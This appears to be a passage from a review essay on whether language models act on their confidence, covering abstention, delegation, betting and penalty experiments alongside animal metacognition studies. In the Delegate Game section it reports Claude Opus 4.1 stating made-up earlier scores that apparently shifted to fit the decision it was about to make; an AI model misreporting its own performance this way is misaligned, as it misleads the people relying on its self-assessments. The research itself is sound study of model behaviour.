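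The behaviour may not vary enough either. Kumaran and colleagues dropped Llama 3.1 70B from their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. You and colleagues included a model in their main experiments only if it asked for help between 5% and 95% of the time when help was free and the expert was 80% accurate. These rules are sensible for estimating a slope, but they remove the models most like Model B. A finding that every remaining model uses its confidence may therefore not apply to models in general.

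If the penalty is explicit and the model understands the scoring, answering when its confidence is below the threshold is evidence against the idea that confidence guides its decisions. Llama's 4% abstention rate doesn't show this, because the prompt in that phase recommended caution without setting a penalty, and Llama may have judged its answers good enough.

Researchers need to test separately whether a model understands the scoring. You and colleagues gave seven models the probability of being right alone, the expert's accuracy and the penalty for asking, with no factual question to answer. The models chose the action with the higher expected score only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time, even though they could nearly always identify the larger of two numbers. Always choosing the same action would have been correct 50% of the time. A model's apparent failure to use its confidence could therefore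 be partly a failure to combine probabilities and penalties.

Choosing a prompt because it produces the desired behaviour is a subtler problem. When Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B the threshold instruction they had used for GPT-4o, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. They then generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced 100% abstention at the highest threshold. This choice made it likely that abstention would rise with the threshold, so the rise is weak evidence of how Gemma responds to such instructions in general. The test of whether Gemma abstained on the questions where its confidence was lowest is still informative, because the choice of prompt did not guarantee that result. The selection is also less worrying because 13 of the 20 paraphrases produced over 80% abstention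 at the highest threshold. A stronger design would choose the prompt on separate questions and report how steeply abstention rises with the threshold for all 20 paraphrases.

### Calibrated but incoherent

Confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still not behave like probabilities. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that always reports its overall accuracy, say 60%, as its confidence in an answer. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it would also assign 60% to each of two incompatible answers. Those add up to 120%, and coherent credences in incompatible answers can't exceed 100% in total.

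Matta and colleagues developed *CoherenceBench* to look for such failures. It checks whether confidence in rival answers adds up to 100%, whether rephrasing a question changes the confidence, and whether confidence in a two-step question fits the confidence in its parts. In the main experiment, which used a Qwen reasoning model, stated confidence and answer probability were usually close to 100%. Stated confidence in the rival answers to a question added up to about 600% on average. The model still did well on the two-step check, because its confidence was usually near 100% for both the parts and the whole question, and 100% times 100% is 100%.

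Sampling confidence was the best calibrated of the three measures, although its error of 0.251 was still large. On 31% of the two-step questions, sampling confidence was higher for the whole question than for the second step given the correct answer to the first. Matta and colleagues treat this as incoherent because the second step should be easier than the whole question.

That inference does not follow, because a coherent person could do the same. For example, someone might be asked to name the mayor of the city where a certain author was born. They might be sure that the author was born in London, and sure who the mayor of London is. If they then learn that the author was born in Hull, they might have no idea who the mayor is. Their confidence falls because they were wrong about the first step, so the 31% probably includes some cases where the answers are coherent.

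Sampling confidence differed by 0.163 on average between two versions of the same question, although some of this could be chance, since each confidence estimate came from 16 samples. Better calibration doesn't necessarily remove this sensitivity to wording. When Matta and colleagues told a small Llama model to think step by step, its calibration error fell by 22% and its answers to two-step questions became more consistent, but its sensitivity to rephrasing hardly changed.

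A shift of 0.163 could move confidence on a question from 0.7 to above the 0.8 threshold and change which decision is correct. Experimenters should therefore word the question identically in the confidence run and the decision run, and give less weight to decisions on questions where confidence is close to the threshold.

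## Testing whether the model abstains when it is unsure

The simplest way to act on low confidence is to leave a question unanswered. Psychologists tested animals for this behavior long before anyone tested language models. An animal can't report how sure it is, so the experimenter gives it a difficult task with an option to skip, and records when it skips.

### Opting out in animals

*The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) describes a 1995 experiment in which David Smith and colleagues tested a bottlenose dolphin named Natua. On half the trials Natua heard a tone of 2,100 Hz and had to touch a "High" response. On the others he heard a tone between 1,200 and 2,099 Hz and had to touch "Low". A third response let him skip the tone and go on to an easy one. He skipped most often at about 2,085 Hz, where he could barely tell the tone from the 2,100 Hz one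 and was likely to make a mistake. Around that pitch he also tended to swim slowly, hesitate and waggle his head, according to observers who did not know which tone he had heard.

Critics such as John Staddon and Mike Le Pelley replied that Natua might have learned to avoid tones near 2,085 Hz because they had often led to errors and seldom to rewards, without any sense of being unsure. They built mathematical models of this, in which past rewards and errors set the strength of each response at each point along the scale of tones. Near the boundary, "High" and "Low" are both weak, so skipping is the strongest response.

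Smith and colleagues object that no animal could hear 2,085 Hz as a separate kind of tone, since it is only about a ninth of a semitone below 2,100 Hz. But the critics' models don't require a separate kind of tone. Natua could have learned to skip whenever a tone sounded in between to him, even if the same tone sounded different from one trial to the next. Smith and colleagues also object that the models would fit the behaviour of a person who was obviously thinking about their own doubts. That may be true, but then we can't tell from the pattern of skipping which explanation is right, which is close to the critics' point. In *Animal Metacognition*, Smith, Beran and colleagues accept that some of the experimental designs are open to the criticism.

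Robert Hampton's 2001 experiment with rhesus monkeys is harder to explain as learned avoidance. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then either took a memory test or declined it for a less preferred food. The monkeys declined more tests after long delays. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* notes that they stayed accurate on the tests they chose to take. Smith and colleagues stress that when the monkeys made their choice, nothing in front of them could have become associated with failure. Hampton also included trials with the usual delay but no picture beforehand. The monkeys declined far more of these tests, apparently because they had nothing to remember.

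*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reports a consensus that simple association cannot fully explain such results in great apes and some macaques. It also discusses other explanations, including *response competition*, in which an animal that can answer or skip at the same moment skips merely because no answer attracts it strongly enough. Experimenters can guard against this by making the animal decide whether to take the test before it begins. Apes and macaques still decline sensibly under these conditions.

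Subias and colleagues also discuss Josef Perner's point that being unsure is different from knowing that one is unsure. An animal's uncertainty might guide its behaviour even if the animal isn't aware of it. This distinction matters for studying self-awareness, but a credence only has to play its role in producing behaviour, so a model that was unsure without knowing it could still meet the criterion.

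Opting out shows only whether confidence is above or below some level. Adam Kepecs's laboratory measured confidence more finely in rats by making them wait for a reward that came only if their choice had been right. A more confident rat should be willing to wait longer before giving up. The wait resembles the detour of Ramsey's traveller, except that it should grow with confidence rather than shrink. Sanders (2013), in *A computational framework for understanding decision confidence*, found that rats' waiting times followed the patterns that a statistical model of confidence predicts. People's waiting times also correlated strongly with their stated confidence. Kepecs and Mainen, in *A computational framework for the study of confidence*, prefer graded bets of this kind to other measures. But a language model gives up nothing by waiting, so most abstention experiments rely on yes-or-no choices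 over many questions.

### Giving language models a way out

Kumaran and colleagues gave language models something like Natua's third response. Their 1,000 four-option questions came from SimpleQA, a collection of obscure factual questions. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the options are Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and "Golden Gate". When GPT-4o had to choose one of the four, it was right 63.7% of the time.

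The models then saw the same questions with a fifth option to decline. The prompt told them to be very careful and to choose option 5 if they saw no clearly correct answer. It also warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong.

One way to judge such a result is to compare the subject's accuracy on tests it chose to take with its accuracy on tests it had to take. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* reports that monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate, getting 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer right, against 63.7% when it had to answer them all. If it gave the same answers in both runs, it chose to answer about 47% of the questions it got right when it had to answer them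 all, and about 37% of those it got wrong.

GPT-4o's choices to answer or decline followed its confidence more closely than whether its answers were correct. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the probability of declining, using the calibrated answer probability from the first run as the measure of confidence. The slope was −4.87, and GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at about 77% confidence. This curve gives a 70% chance of declining at 60% confidence and a 29% chance at 95%. Model A's chance of declining was 100% at 60% confidence and 0% at 95%, while Model B's was 0% at both levels. GPT-4o is clearly different from Model B, but its choices depend much less sharply on confidence than Model A's.

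Natua's critics could not raise quite the same objection here, because GPT-4o received no rewards during the test and so could not learn along the way which questions went badly. But it might have learned this in training. Kumaran and colleagues therefore measured three other things that might explain why it declined:

- *Difficulty* was the share of 20 further runs, with the options in different positions, in which GPT-4o chose the right answer.
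- *Retrievability* was how closely the question matched the text of Wikipedia articles that a search for it returned.
- *Wording* was a set of ten numbers that summarized the meaning and form of the question.

Confidence predicted whether GPT-4o would decline to answer much better than difficulty, wording or retrievability did. Pseudo-R², a measure of fit that is 0 when a predictor is of no help, was 0.106 for confidence, 0.019 for difficulty, 0.017 for wording and 0.005 for retrievability. In an equation that contained all of them, confidence had about ten times the effect of difficulty, retrievability or the strongest of the ten wording numbers, after adjustment for their different scales. Even this equation had a pseudo-R² of only 0.139, so a good deal of GPT-4o's declining remains unexplained.

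### Telling the model where to draw the line

The careful prompt left GPT-4o to decide how confident it had to be to answer. In the phase with instructed thresholds, Kumaran and colleagues set the threshold themselves. They instructed GPT-4o to silently estimate its chance of being right before replying, and they changed option 5 to asking an all-knowing model for advice. They ran all 1,000 questions at each of 11 thresholds.

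Adding GPT-4o's earlier confidence to an equation that contained only the threshold raised the pseudo-R² from 0.11 to 0.24. Difficulty, retrievability and wording again added little.

GPT-4o did not follow the instruction exactly, though. A model that did would switch from answering to declining when the threshold rose past its own confidence. If $C$ is GPT-4o's confidence in percent, the threshold at which it was equally likely to do either was roughly

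$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6.$$

GPT-4o was too cautious at every level of confidence. At a threshold of 50%, the fitted curve gives it about a 54% chance of declining when its confidence is 80%, and a 78% chance when its confidence is 60%, even though both confidence levels are above the threshold.

The 1.80 in the equation, which Kumaran and colleagues call the *scale*, means that one extra point of confidence offset 1.8 extra points of threshold. The scale should be 1, which would mean that the model gives its confidence and the threshold equal weight. A model with a scale of 1 could still be too cautious or too bold overall.

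The other three models also declined more often when their confidence was lower, but their rates of declining and their scales varied widely. The table's accuracy on answered questions is calculated from each model's shares of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Right when it had to answer | Declined when free to | Right on the questions it answered | Scale with instructed thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
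| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 1.80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 1.05 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 1.49 |

When free to decline, Gemma switched from declining to answering at about 38% confidence and DeepSeek at about 74%. The careful prompt set no penalty, so there was no correct switching point. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the two models may have learned to weigh errors against unnecessary abstentions differently, perhaps through training on human feedback.

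The careful prompt never mentions confidence, so it comes closer to testing what the model does of its own accord. The threshold prompt tells the model to consult its confidence, so a positive result shows that it can do so on request. The threshold prompt also gives the model the decision rule, whereas a model that knows only the penalty has to work out the threshold itself. Stricter thresholds raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered by only about 1.1 percentage points for every ten-point increase in the threshold.

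### A contest between the options

Response competition is a serious possibility in these experiments because option 5 is listed with the four answers, and all five are candidates for the next token. A model that simply gives the most probable reply will choose an answer if one stands out, but it may choose option 5 when the four answers have similar probabilities, without separately assessing whether it knows the answer.

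Whether the model declined would then still depend on its confidence, so it would meet the first condition of the criterion. But that dependence would be a by-product of the multiple-choice format, so it would give us no reason to expect the model to search the web or hedge when unsure.

Some evidence suggests that option 5 does more than compete with the other four options for probability. If it only competed, it would reduce their probabilities by the same proportion, leaving their relative probabilities unchanged. Kumaran and colleagues found that these relative probabilities changed in all four models, and changed more on the questions a model declined (nearly three times as much on average for Qwen). They interpret this as a sign that a model reconsiders the answers when its confidence is low. However, the prompt also changed between the two runs, and any change of prompt might shift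 the probabilities more when the options are close than when one is far ahead.

Stated confidence provides better evidence. In a separate run, Kumaran and colleagues showed each model a question with the answer it had given, and asked it to choose one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were worse than answer probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the two measures were only loosely correlated (about 0.3 to 0.4). Yet in all four models and both phases, adding the ratings to answer probability improved predictions of when the model would decline. So the strength of the competing answers, as measured in the first run, is not the only predictor of declining. But the ratings might have added something other than confidence, such as an impression of how hard the question looked.

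### Handing the question to a teammate

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests models without asking them for a confidence number. Each model first answered a set of factual or scientific questions by itself. It then played the *Delegate Game*, in which it could either answer a question or pass it to a teammate, and had to maximize the team's correct answers. The prompt showed how the teammate had done on 50 earlier questions.

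The best choice is easy to define when there is no penalty. If the teammate is right 40% of the time, the model should pass on any question it has less than a 40% chance of getting right. To play well, it needs a rough idea of its teammate's ability and some signal of its own chances on each question.

Ackerman tested 17 models on four sets of questions, two multiple choice and two short answer. He first checked whether the models kept the questions they had got right when working alone. He used a *partial correlation*, which measures how closely two things are related after removing what other features explain. These features included the topic, the question's length, the type of answer it called for, the share of characters that weren't letters and, for the scientific questions, human ratings of difficulty.

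Many of the partial correlations were statistically significant, but the largest was only 0.3, and few models had a significant one on all four sets. A model scores badly on this measure if it does not use its confidence or if its confidence is a poor guide to the truth. For the models whose token probabilities were available, the AUROC of those probabilities was between 0.5 and 0.75, so for some of these models the probabilities were little better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

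Ackerman's second measure avoids this problem by replacing correctness with *entropy*, which is a measure of how widely the model's probability is spread over the possible answers:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

With four options, entropy is 2 bits if the model considers them equally likely and 0 if it is certain of one. It is about 0.24 bits if the model gives 97% to one option and 1% to each of the others. Most of the models with token probabilities passed significantly more often on multiple-choice questions where their entropy had been high. The highest partial correlation was nearly 0.5. The relationship was weaker when models reasoned before answering, probably because they ended up almost certain of every answer, so their entropy hardly varied.

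The models used their confidence, but this seldom helped much. A team should be able to outperform both of its members if each question goes to the member more likely to answer it correctly. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved this on any set of questions, gaining 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of them.

Some models lost points because they were generally reluctant to delegate. Nearly all of them delegated more questions when the teammate was better, but some rarely delegated even when the teammate had got all 50 earlier questions right. OpenAI's models were almost always biased towards answering, and GPT-5's bias was the strongest. These models may answer out of habit even when they believe the teammate is more likely to be right.

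The objection about response competition also applies to the ordinary Delegate Game, since the model can answer or delegate in the same reply. Ackerman therefore tried a version in which the model first said only whether it would answer. If it chose to answer, it was then shown the question again. This is similar to making a monkey decide whether to take a memory test before the test begins. The relationship with entropy became weaker but generally remained. Ackerman ran this version only on models that had already done well in the main game, so the results do not show how common the ability is.

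In his *Second Chance Game*, Ackerman tested whether models can work out what they would answer. He showed a model a question from the earlier test but not the answer it had given, told it that the answer was wrong, and asked for a different one. Sometimes the earlier answer had been right. A model can do this reliably only if it can work out what it would have answered and then avoid that answer. For comparison, Ackerman told the model in other runs that its earlier answer had been lost and asked it to choose again.

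Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but even the best did so only about half as often as they should have. They might also have succeeded by other means, such as guessing at random, choosing something implausible or answering more erratically. Ackerman could rule out all three on both sets of multiple-choice questions only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. The models that did best on this test were generally not the ones that did best at delegating, so a model may be able to tell that it is unsure but not to anticipate its answer.

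The models Ackerman tested came out between February 2024 and August 2025, and those that Kumaran and colleagues tested also date from 2024 and 2025. In the Delegate Game, newer models tended to keep more of the questions they could answer correctly, and this trend was statistically significant on three of the four sets. Models from 2026 may therefore do better. However, neither experiment provides much evidence about models that reason at length before they decide.

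### How hard a question looks

The main alternative explanation is that the model reacts to how hard a question looks. Many people could tell that a question about the exact length of an obscure song is hard without checking whether they knew the answer. A model could have learned from its training text that people often say "I don't know" to such questions. It would then decline many of the questions it was unsure about without using its uncertainty.

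Models in the Delegate Game sometimes explained their decisions by assessing their own knowledge. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, said it passed on a question about the length of a song because the question required precise knowledge that it was unlikely to have. It also claimed to have got 22% of the earlier questions right. On other questions it put its score at 64%, although the prompt had not told it how it had done. Ackerman suspects that it was adjusting the figure to fit the decision it was about to make.

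The surface features of a question clearly affected whether models delegated it. In Ackerman's results, these features often predicted delegation at least as well as entropy or correctness did. They could also mislead the models, since nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with *better* performance. For instance, several models delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those.

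Kumaran and colleagues controlled for difficulty by measuring how often GPT-4o got each question right, which may be quite different from how hard the question looked. Their control makes it unlikely that GPT-4o declined simply because the questions were hard for it, but it does not account for how hard they looked. The control was even weaker for the other three models because it used GPT-4o's accuracy instead of their own. When Kumaran and colleagues later measured difficulty for Gemma itself, the correlation with the GPT-4o measure was only 0.44.

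The wording control addresses the questions' surface features more directly, but it is crude because its ten numbers captured 23% of the variation in a standard numerical representation of the questions. They may have reflected a question's broad subject but not that it asked for an exact date. The retrievability control also has gaps, because the search found nothing for 32% of the questions and Kumaran and colleagues scored all of these as zero.

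Ackerman came closest to measuring how hard a question looks. He asked the models with available token probabilities to estimate what share of college-educated people would know the answer to each question, and then controlled for this estimate along with the other features. Most of these models still passed on more questions when their entropy was high. This control may be too strict, because a model that finds a question easy may overestimate how many people know the answer. Controlling for the estimate would then also remove some of the effect of the model's own confidence.

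Ackerman also tested the same models in other ways. When he asked them how likely they were to get a question right, their replies were generally more closely tied to the question's surface features than their choices in the Delegate Game were. This strengthens the suspicion that the stated confidence in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment partly reflected how the questions looked. In Ackerman's third test, which had no teammate, the model could either pass or answer and gain or lose a point. Its choices followed apparent difficulty more closely than they did in the Delegate Game. The experiment with the fifth option resembles this third test more than it resembles the Delegate Game, so apparent difficulty may have had more influence on its results.

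A better test would change what the model knows while keeping the question the same, as Hampton did when he left out the picture. Hampton (2009) argues that the link between knowing and declining is most informative when the experimenter controls what the subject knows, for example by teaching it some of the answers and withholding others. With a language model, an experimenter could invent two sets of facts, train one copy of the model on each set, and ask both copies about all of them. Both copies would get the same questions, but only one would have been taught the answer to each. If each copy mostly declined questions about the facts it had never seen, the way the questions looked could not explain the difference between the copies. Another option is to change the confidence signal inside the model, as Kumaran and colleagues did in a further phase of their experiment.

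Changing the instructed threshold also leaves the question itself unchanged. If GPT-4o answers a question at a threshold of 20% and declines it at 80%, its choice cannot depend only on how hard the question looks. But how hard questions look might still influence which ones it declines at any one threshold.

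## Testing whether decisions change with the stakes

Someone who is 90% sure that a mushroom is edible can sensibly say so in a quiz and still refuse to eat it. Her credence is the same in both cases, but a mistake in the quiz would lose her a point, while eating a poisonous mushroom could kill her. If a model's confidence works like a credence, its decisions should likewise depend on both how confident it is and how bad a mistake would be.

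Experimenters can test whether a model's decisions change with the stakes by raising the penalty for mistakes, $L$. Under the scoring rule used earlier, the model should answer when its confidence is above $L/(1+L)$ and decline when it is below. A model that is 60% sure should therefore answer when the penalty is below 1.5 and decline when it is above 1.5.

### Answering at every penalty

In January 2026, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* introduced RiskEval, a test that varies the penalty from 0.1 to 100 and so moves the threshold from 9% to 99%. Ten models, all released in 2025, answered questions from three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which is extremely hard; GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science; and GSM8K, which covers school mathematics. The prompt gave the scoring rule and asked for the model's best answer and its confidence.

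The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose. To measure how much this lowered their scores, RiskEval calculates the score each model would have received if it had answered only when its stated confidence reached the threshold. It divides all scores by $1+L$, as in normalized regret. On this scale, a model that answers everything and is right 30% of the time scores about −0.61 at a penalty of 10, and a model that declines everything scores 0.

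The table gives average scores at penalties of 10 or more for four of the ten models. "Rule" is the score a model would get by following its stated confidence.

| Model | HLE, actual | HLE, rule | GPQA, actual | GPQA, rule | GSM8K, actual | GSM8K, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 | −0.181 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.022 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | −0.274 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
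| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | −0.063 | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3-Next-Think | −0.790 | −0.369 | −0.262 | −0.030 | 0.011 | 0.020 |

GPT-5-mini's score on HLE would have improved from −0.537 to −0.087 if it had followed its stated confidence. The score would still have been negative because the stated confidence was far too high, averaging 67% on questions the model mostly got wrong. If the confidence had been calibrated, following it could not have lost points on average.

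The GPQA results are stronger evidence because GPT-5-mini was fairly well calibrated there, with a calibration error of 0.089. Its average confidence was 86%, and at a penalty of 10, the rule already requires 91% confidence to answer. Yet its decisions agreed with the rule only 16% of the time. GPT-5-nano was equally well calibrated and less confident, but its decisions agreed with the rule only 0.5% of the time. The GSM8K results are weak evidence because the models got most questions right and had little to gain by declining. GPT-5-nano's confidence was too low on GSM8K, so it would have done slightly worse by following it.

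A second version of the prompt told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, and to reply "ABSTAIN" if they were not confident enough. This made almost no difference, so the problem was not just that the models didn't know they could decline. But both versions also asked for the model's "best answer", which may have encouraged the models to answer.

### Betting against a forecast

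A bet can reveal more than a choice between answering and declining, because the bettor also chooses how much to risk. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) ran three tests of whether seven models act on their confidence. The first used betting, another gave the models a search tool, and another had a user challenge their answers. In each test, the researchers measured confidence separately, then observed what the models did.

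The betting prompts asked the models to maximize either *linear utility*, where every dollar is worth the same, or *logarithmic utility*, where every doubling of one's money is worth the same. Suppose a model believes an event has a 50% chance, but the market prices Yes at 0.25, so that a dollar staked on Yes returns four dollars if the event happens. With linear utility, the model should stake everything, since it doubles its money on average. With logarithmic utility, it should never risk losing everything. If it stakes a fraction $f$ of its capital, it ends up with $1+3f$ times what it had if the event happens and $1-f$ times if it doesn't, so its expected utility is

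$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+3f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-f).$$

This is highest when $3/(1+3f) = 1/(1-f)$, which gives $f = 1/3$. With \$100, the model should bet \$33.33 and end up with either \$200 or \$66.67. For a belief $p$ above the market price $q$, the general formula is

$$f = \frac{p-q}{1-q},$$

which gamblers and investors call the Kelly criterion. At the same price, a belief of 30% would justify a bet of only \$6.67.

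Pal and colleagues first checked that models could place such bets. They offered bets on a fair coin at market prices of 0.25 and 0.75 for heads, so the models hardly needed to form a belief. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash placed the best possible bet every time. The other models often got the amount wrong, but all except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side. The prompt may have caused some of the wrong amounts, because one of its two worked examples uses a \$13.30 bet on No where the Kelly criterion gives \$40.

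The models then bet on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. All the questions opened after the models' training data ended. The right side of a bet depends on the price as well as the forecast, so a model that gives an event a 60% chance should bet on No if the market price implies a 70% chance.

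No model chose the side that matched its own forecast more than 79% of the time, under either kind of utility or either measure of confidence. The GPT models often bet against their forecasts more than half the time, which is worse than chance. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet than making no bet would have been. The models mostly chose the same side under both kinds of utility, so their bets were not random, but they were guided by something other than the confidence that Pal and colleagues had measured.

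The models may have reached a different forecast by the time they bet, because the betting prompt invited them to reason, whereas one of the confidence measures came from a single letter, "T" or "F". When the forecast was close to the market price, a small change could switch the side of the bet, and the match rate counts such a switch as heavily as a bet against a confident forecast. The models also saw the market price only when they bet. That price is evidence, and a sensible forecaster might move towards it, but this would normally make the bet smaller without changing its side.

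Across all three tests, better calibrated models were only slightly more likely to act consistently with their confidence. The average rank correlation between calibration and consistency was 0.17, compared with 0.51 between task performance and consistency. In the betting test, the correlation with calibration ranged from −0.46 to 0.25, depending on the utility and the confidence measure. These figures are too imprecise to show that calibration doesn't matter. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, and one of the eight correlations in the average comes from only three models. Still, the results show that we can't assume a well-calibrated model will act on its confidence.

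### Choices that no set of costs could justify

RiskEval and the betting test both assume that a model tries to maximize the score or utility in its prompt. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, from a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, avoids this assumption. It looks for conditions under which the probabilities a model reports could not be the true beliefs of any rational agent, whatever that agent wanted.

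Yamin and colleagues work out such conditions, which are the two tests described earlier. The first requires choices to move in only one direction as the reported probability rises. Suppose a model treats 30% of patients when it reports a 20% chance of illness, 70% when it reports a 50% chance, and 40% when it reports an 80% chance. This pattern can't be justified if the harm from each kind of mistake is fixed. If treatment becomes more worthwhile between 20% and 50%, it should not become less worthwhile between 50% and 80%.

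The other condition is that the choices must contain no information about the outcome beyond what is in the reports. How bad each result is may depend on the treatment and on whether the patient is ill, but not on anything else about the patient. Two patients with the same reported probability of illness should then have the same chance of being treated. Some choices may still be random, because randomness adds no information about who is ill.

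Yamin and colleagues prove that the two conditions are all that black-box data can test. If the reports and choices meet both, some near-rational agent with those beliefs would have behaved the same way. They count an agent as near-rational even if it chooses partly at random or is reluctant to depart from a default.

They applied the tests to four diagnostic tasks, using GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They found no clear violation of the first condition in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task, but all 16 violated the second. Adding the model's choice to its reported probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by an average of about 5% or 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and 15% for Llama.

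Applied strictly, the conditions rule out all of the reports as the beliefs behind the choices. But a model could fail the second condition even if its reports were based on those beliefs. It may round both 27% and 33% to 30% in its reports, while its choices still reflect the difference. It may also have assessed the same patient slightly differently in the two conversations. The small failures of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are therefore only weak evidence that their reports don't match the beliefs behind their choices.

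Passing both tests doesn't show that a model responds to stakes, because the tests don't specify its preferences. A model that always answers can look like a rational agent with an overwhelming preference for answering. RiskEval counts always answering as a failure because the prompt states the penalty for mistakes.

### Decisions that do follow the stakes

Smolin and Wilder found that the most capable models combine their beliefs with the stakes. Their tasks included kidney disease screening and voting on suspects in the party game Werewolf. They expressed the same stakes in three ways: as a probability threshold, as the relative severity of the two kinds of error, and as betting odds. For example, acting when the probability is 33% or higher is equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm.

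They then tried to predict each decision with one equation:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{act}) = \alpha + \beta\,[\operatorname{logit}(z) - \operatorname{logit}(\tau)].$$

Here $z$ is the belief Smolin and Wilder inferred from the model's other replies, $\tau$ is the threshold that the stakes imply, and $\operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. The equation gives the belief and the threshold equal and opposite effects, so it would predict poorly for a model that ignored the stakes. For the most capable models, it explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in decisions, even when they fitted it to two ways of expressing the stakes and used it to predict decisions under the third. It worked much less well for weaker models.

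Two more experiments found models taking sensible risks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that models' decisions to take on contracts were approximately rational given their own estimates of success. This standard is more lenient than RiskEval's fixed scoring rule, because the analysis assumed only that a model prefers more money to less and inferred the rest of its preferences from its choices.

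In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had models bet an imaginary currency on whether other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. Bets of 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time, and bets of under 1,000 coins about 74%. The models evidently bet more when they had better reason to be confident.

### Why models can follow confidence but ignore penalties

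GPT-4o and the other models that Kumaran and colleagues tested declined more often when they were less confident, while the models in RiskEval hardly reacted to penalties. These results are compatible, because a model could use its confidence to choose which questions to decline without declining more of them when the penalty is higher. For example, it could always decline the 20% of questions it was least sure about.

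*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested what determines how many questions a model declines. The main experiment used 12 versions of four small open models. The prompt stated a threshold, such as 0.75, and a scoring rule: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and the threshold value for declining. In some runs, Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

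The table shows the average share of questions that the models declined.

| Prompt | No rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the added line raised the model's abstention rate, the share of questions it declined to answer, from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention had little room to rise above 93%, but it didn't rise without the line either. In eight other models, raising the threshold never increased abstention by more than 4.8 points, even though several of them declined only about half the questions or fewer and so had room to abstain more.

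This suggests that Kumaran and colleagues' careful prompt, with its fifth option, greatly affected how often models declined. It doesn't undermine their finding about which questions the models declined, because the wording was the same for every question. When Kumaran and colleagues instructed the models to use particular thresholds, the models declined more often as the threshold rose, so Moon's flat result doesn't hold for every model and prompt.

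Penalties may have so little effect because models act on a confidence that researchers haven't measured. RiskEval relies on the confidence models report, and Pal and colleagues accept that none of their measures may capture the belief a model acts on. If a model were privately certain of every answer, it would be rational for it to answer at any penalty. But RiskEval varies the confidence needed to justify answering from 9% to 99%, so hidden confidence would explain the steady answering only if it were almost always above 99%. The models would then have to be extremely overconfident on HLE, where most of their answers were wrong.

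In Moon's experiment, models also sometimes declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a higher one, which no fixed confidence, hidden or not, can explain. Without the added line, this happened on an average of 13.5% of questions, but the figure depends on how abstentions are counted. When Moon counted only replies that declined in their first sentence, it was at most 2.3% for every model outside the OLMo 3 family. With the added line, such reversals were rare, and a hidden confidence below 50% on nearly every question could explain the constant abstention.

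Another possibility is that models can't turn a penalty into a threshold and compare their confidence with it. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, found that older models often did this badly in one step but did better in stages. In their *prompt chaining* method, the model answers the question, estimates its confidence in a second call, and weighs the rewards and penalties in a third. With a penalty of 8, this raised GPT-4o's average score per question on GPQA from −3.21 to −0.05. Reasoning models improved too, and DeepSeek-R1's score rose from −1.41 to −0.23. Listing the same steps in a single prompt rarely helped.

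But the difficulty of working out a threshold can't explain the results in Wu and colleagues' most extreme case, in which a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. Declining was the better choice unless a model was certain of its answer, in which case the two choices were equal. Yet the models declined only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions. When the researchers presented the same rewards as a pure gamble, with no question to answer, the models declined 93% to 99% of the time, so they understood the payoffs well enough.

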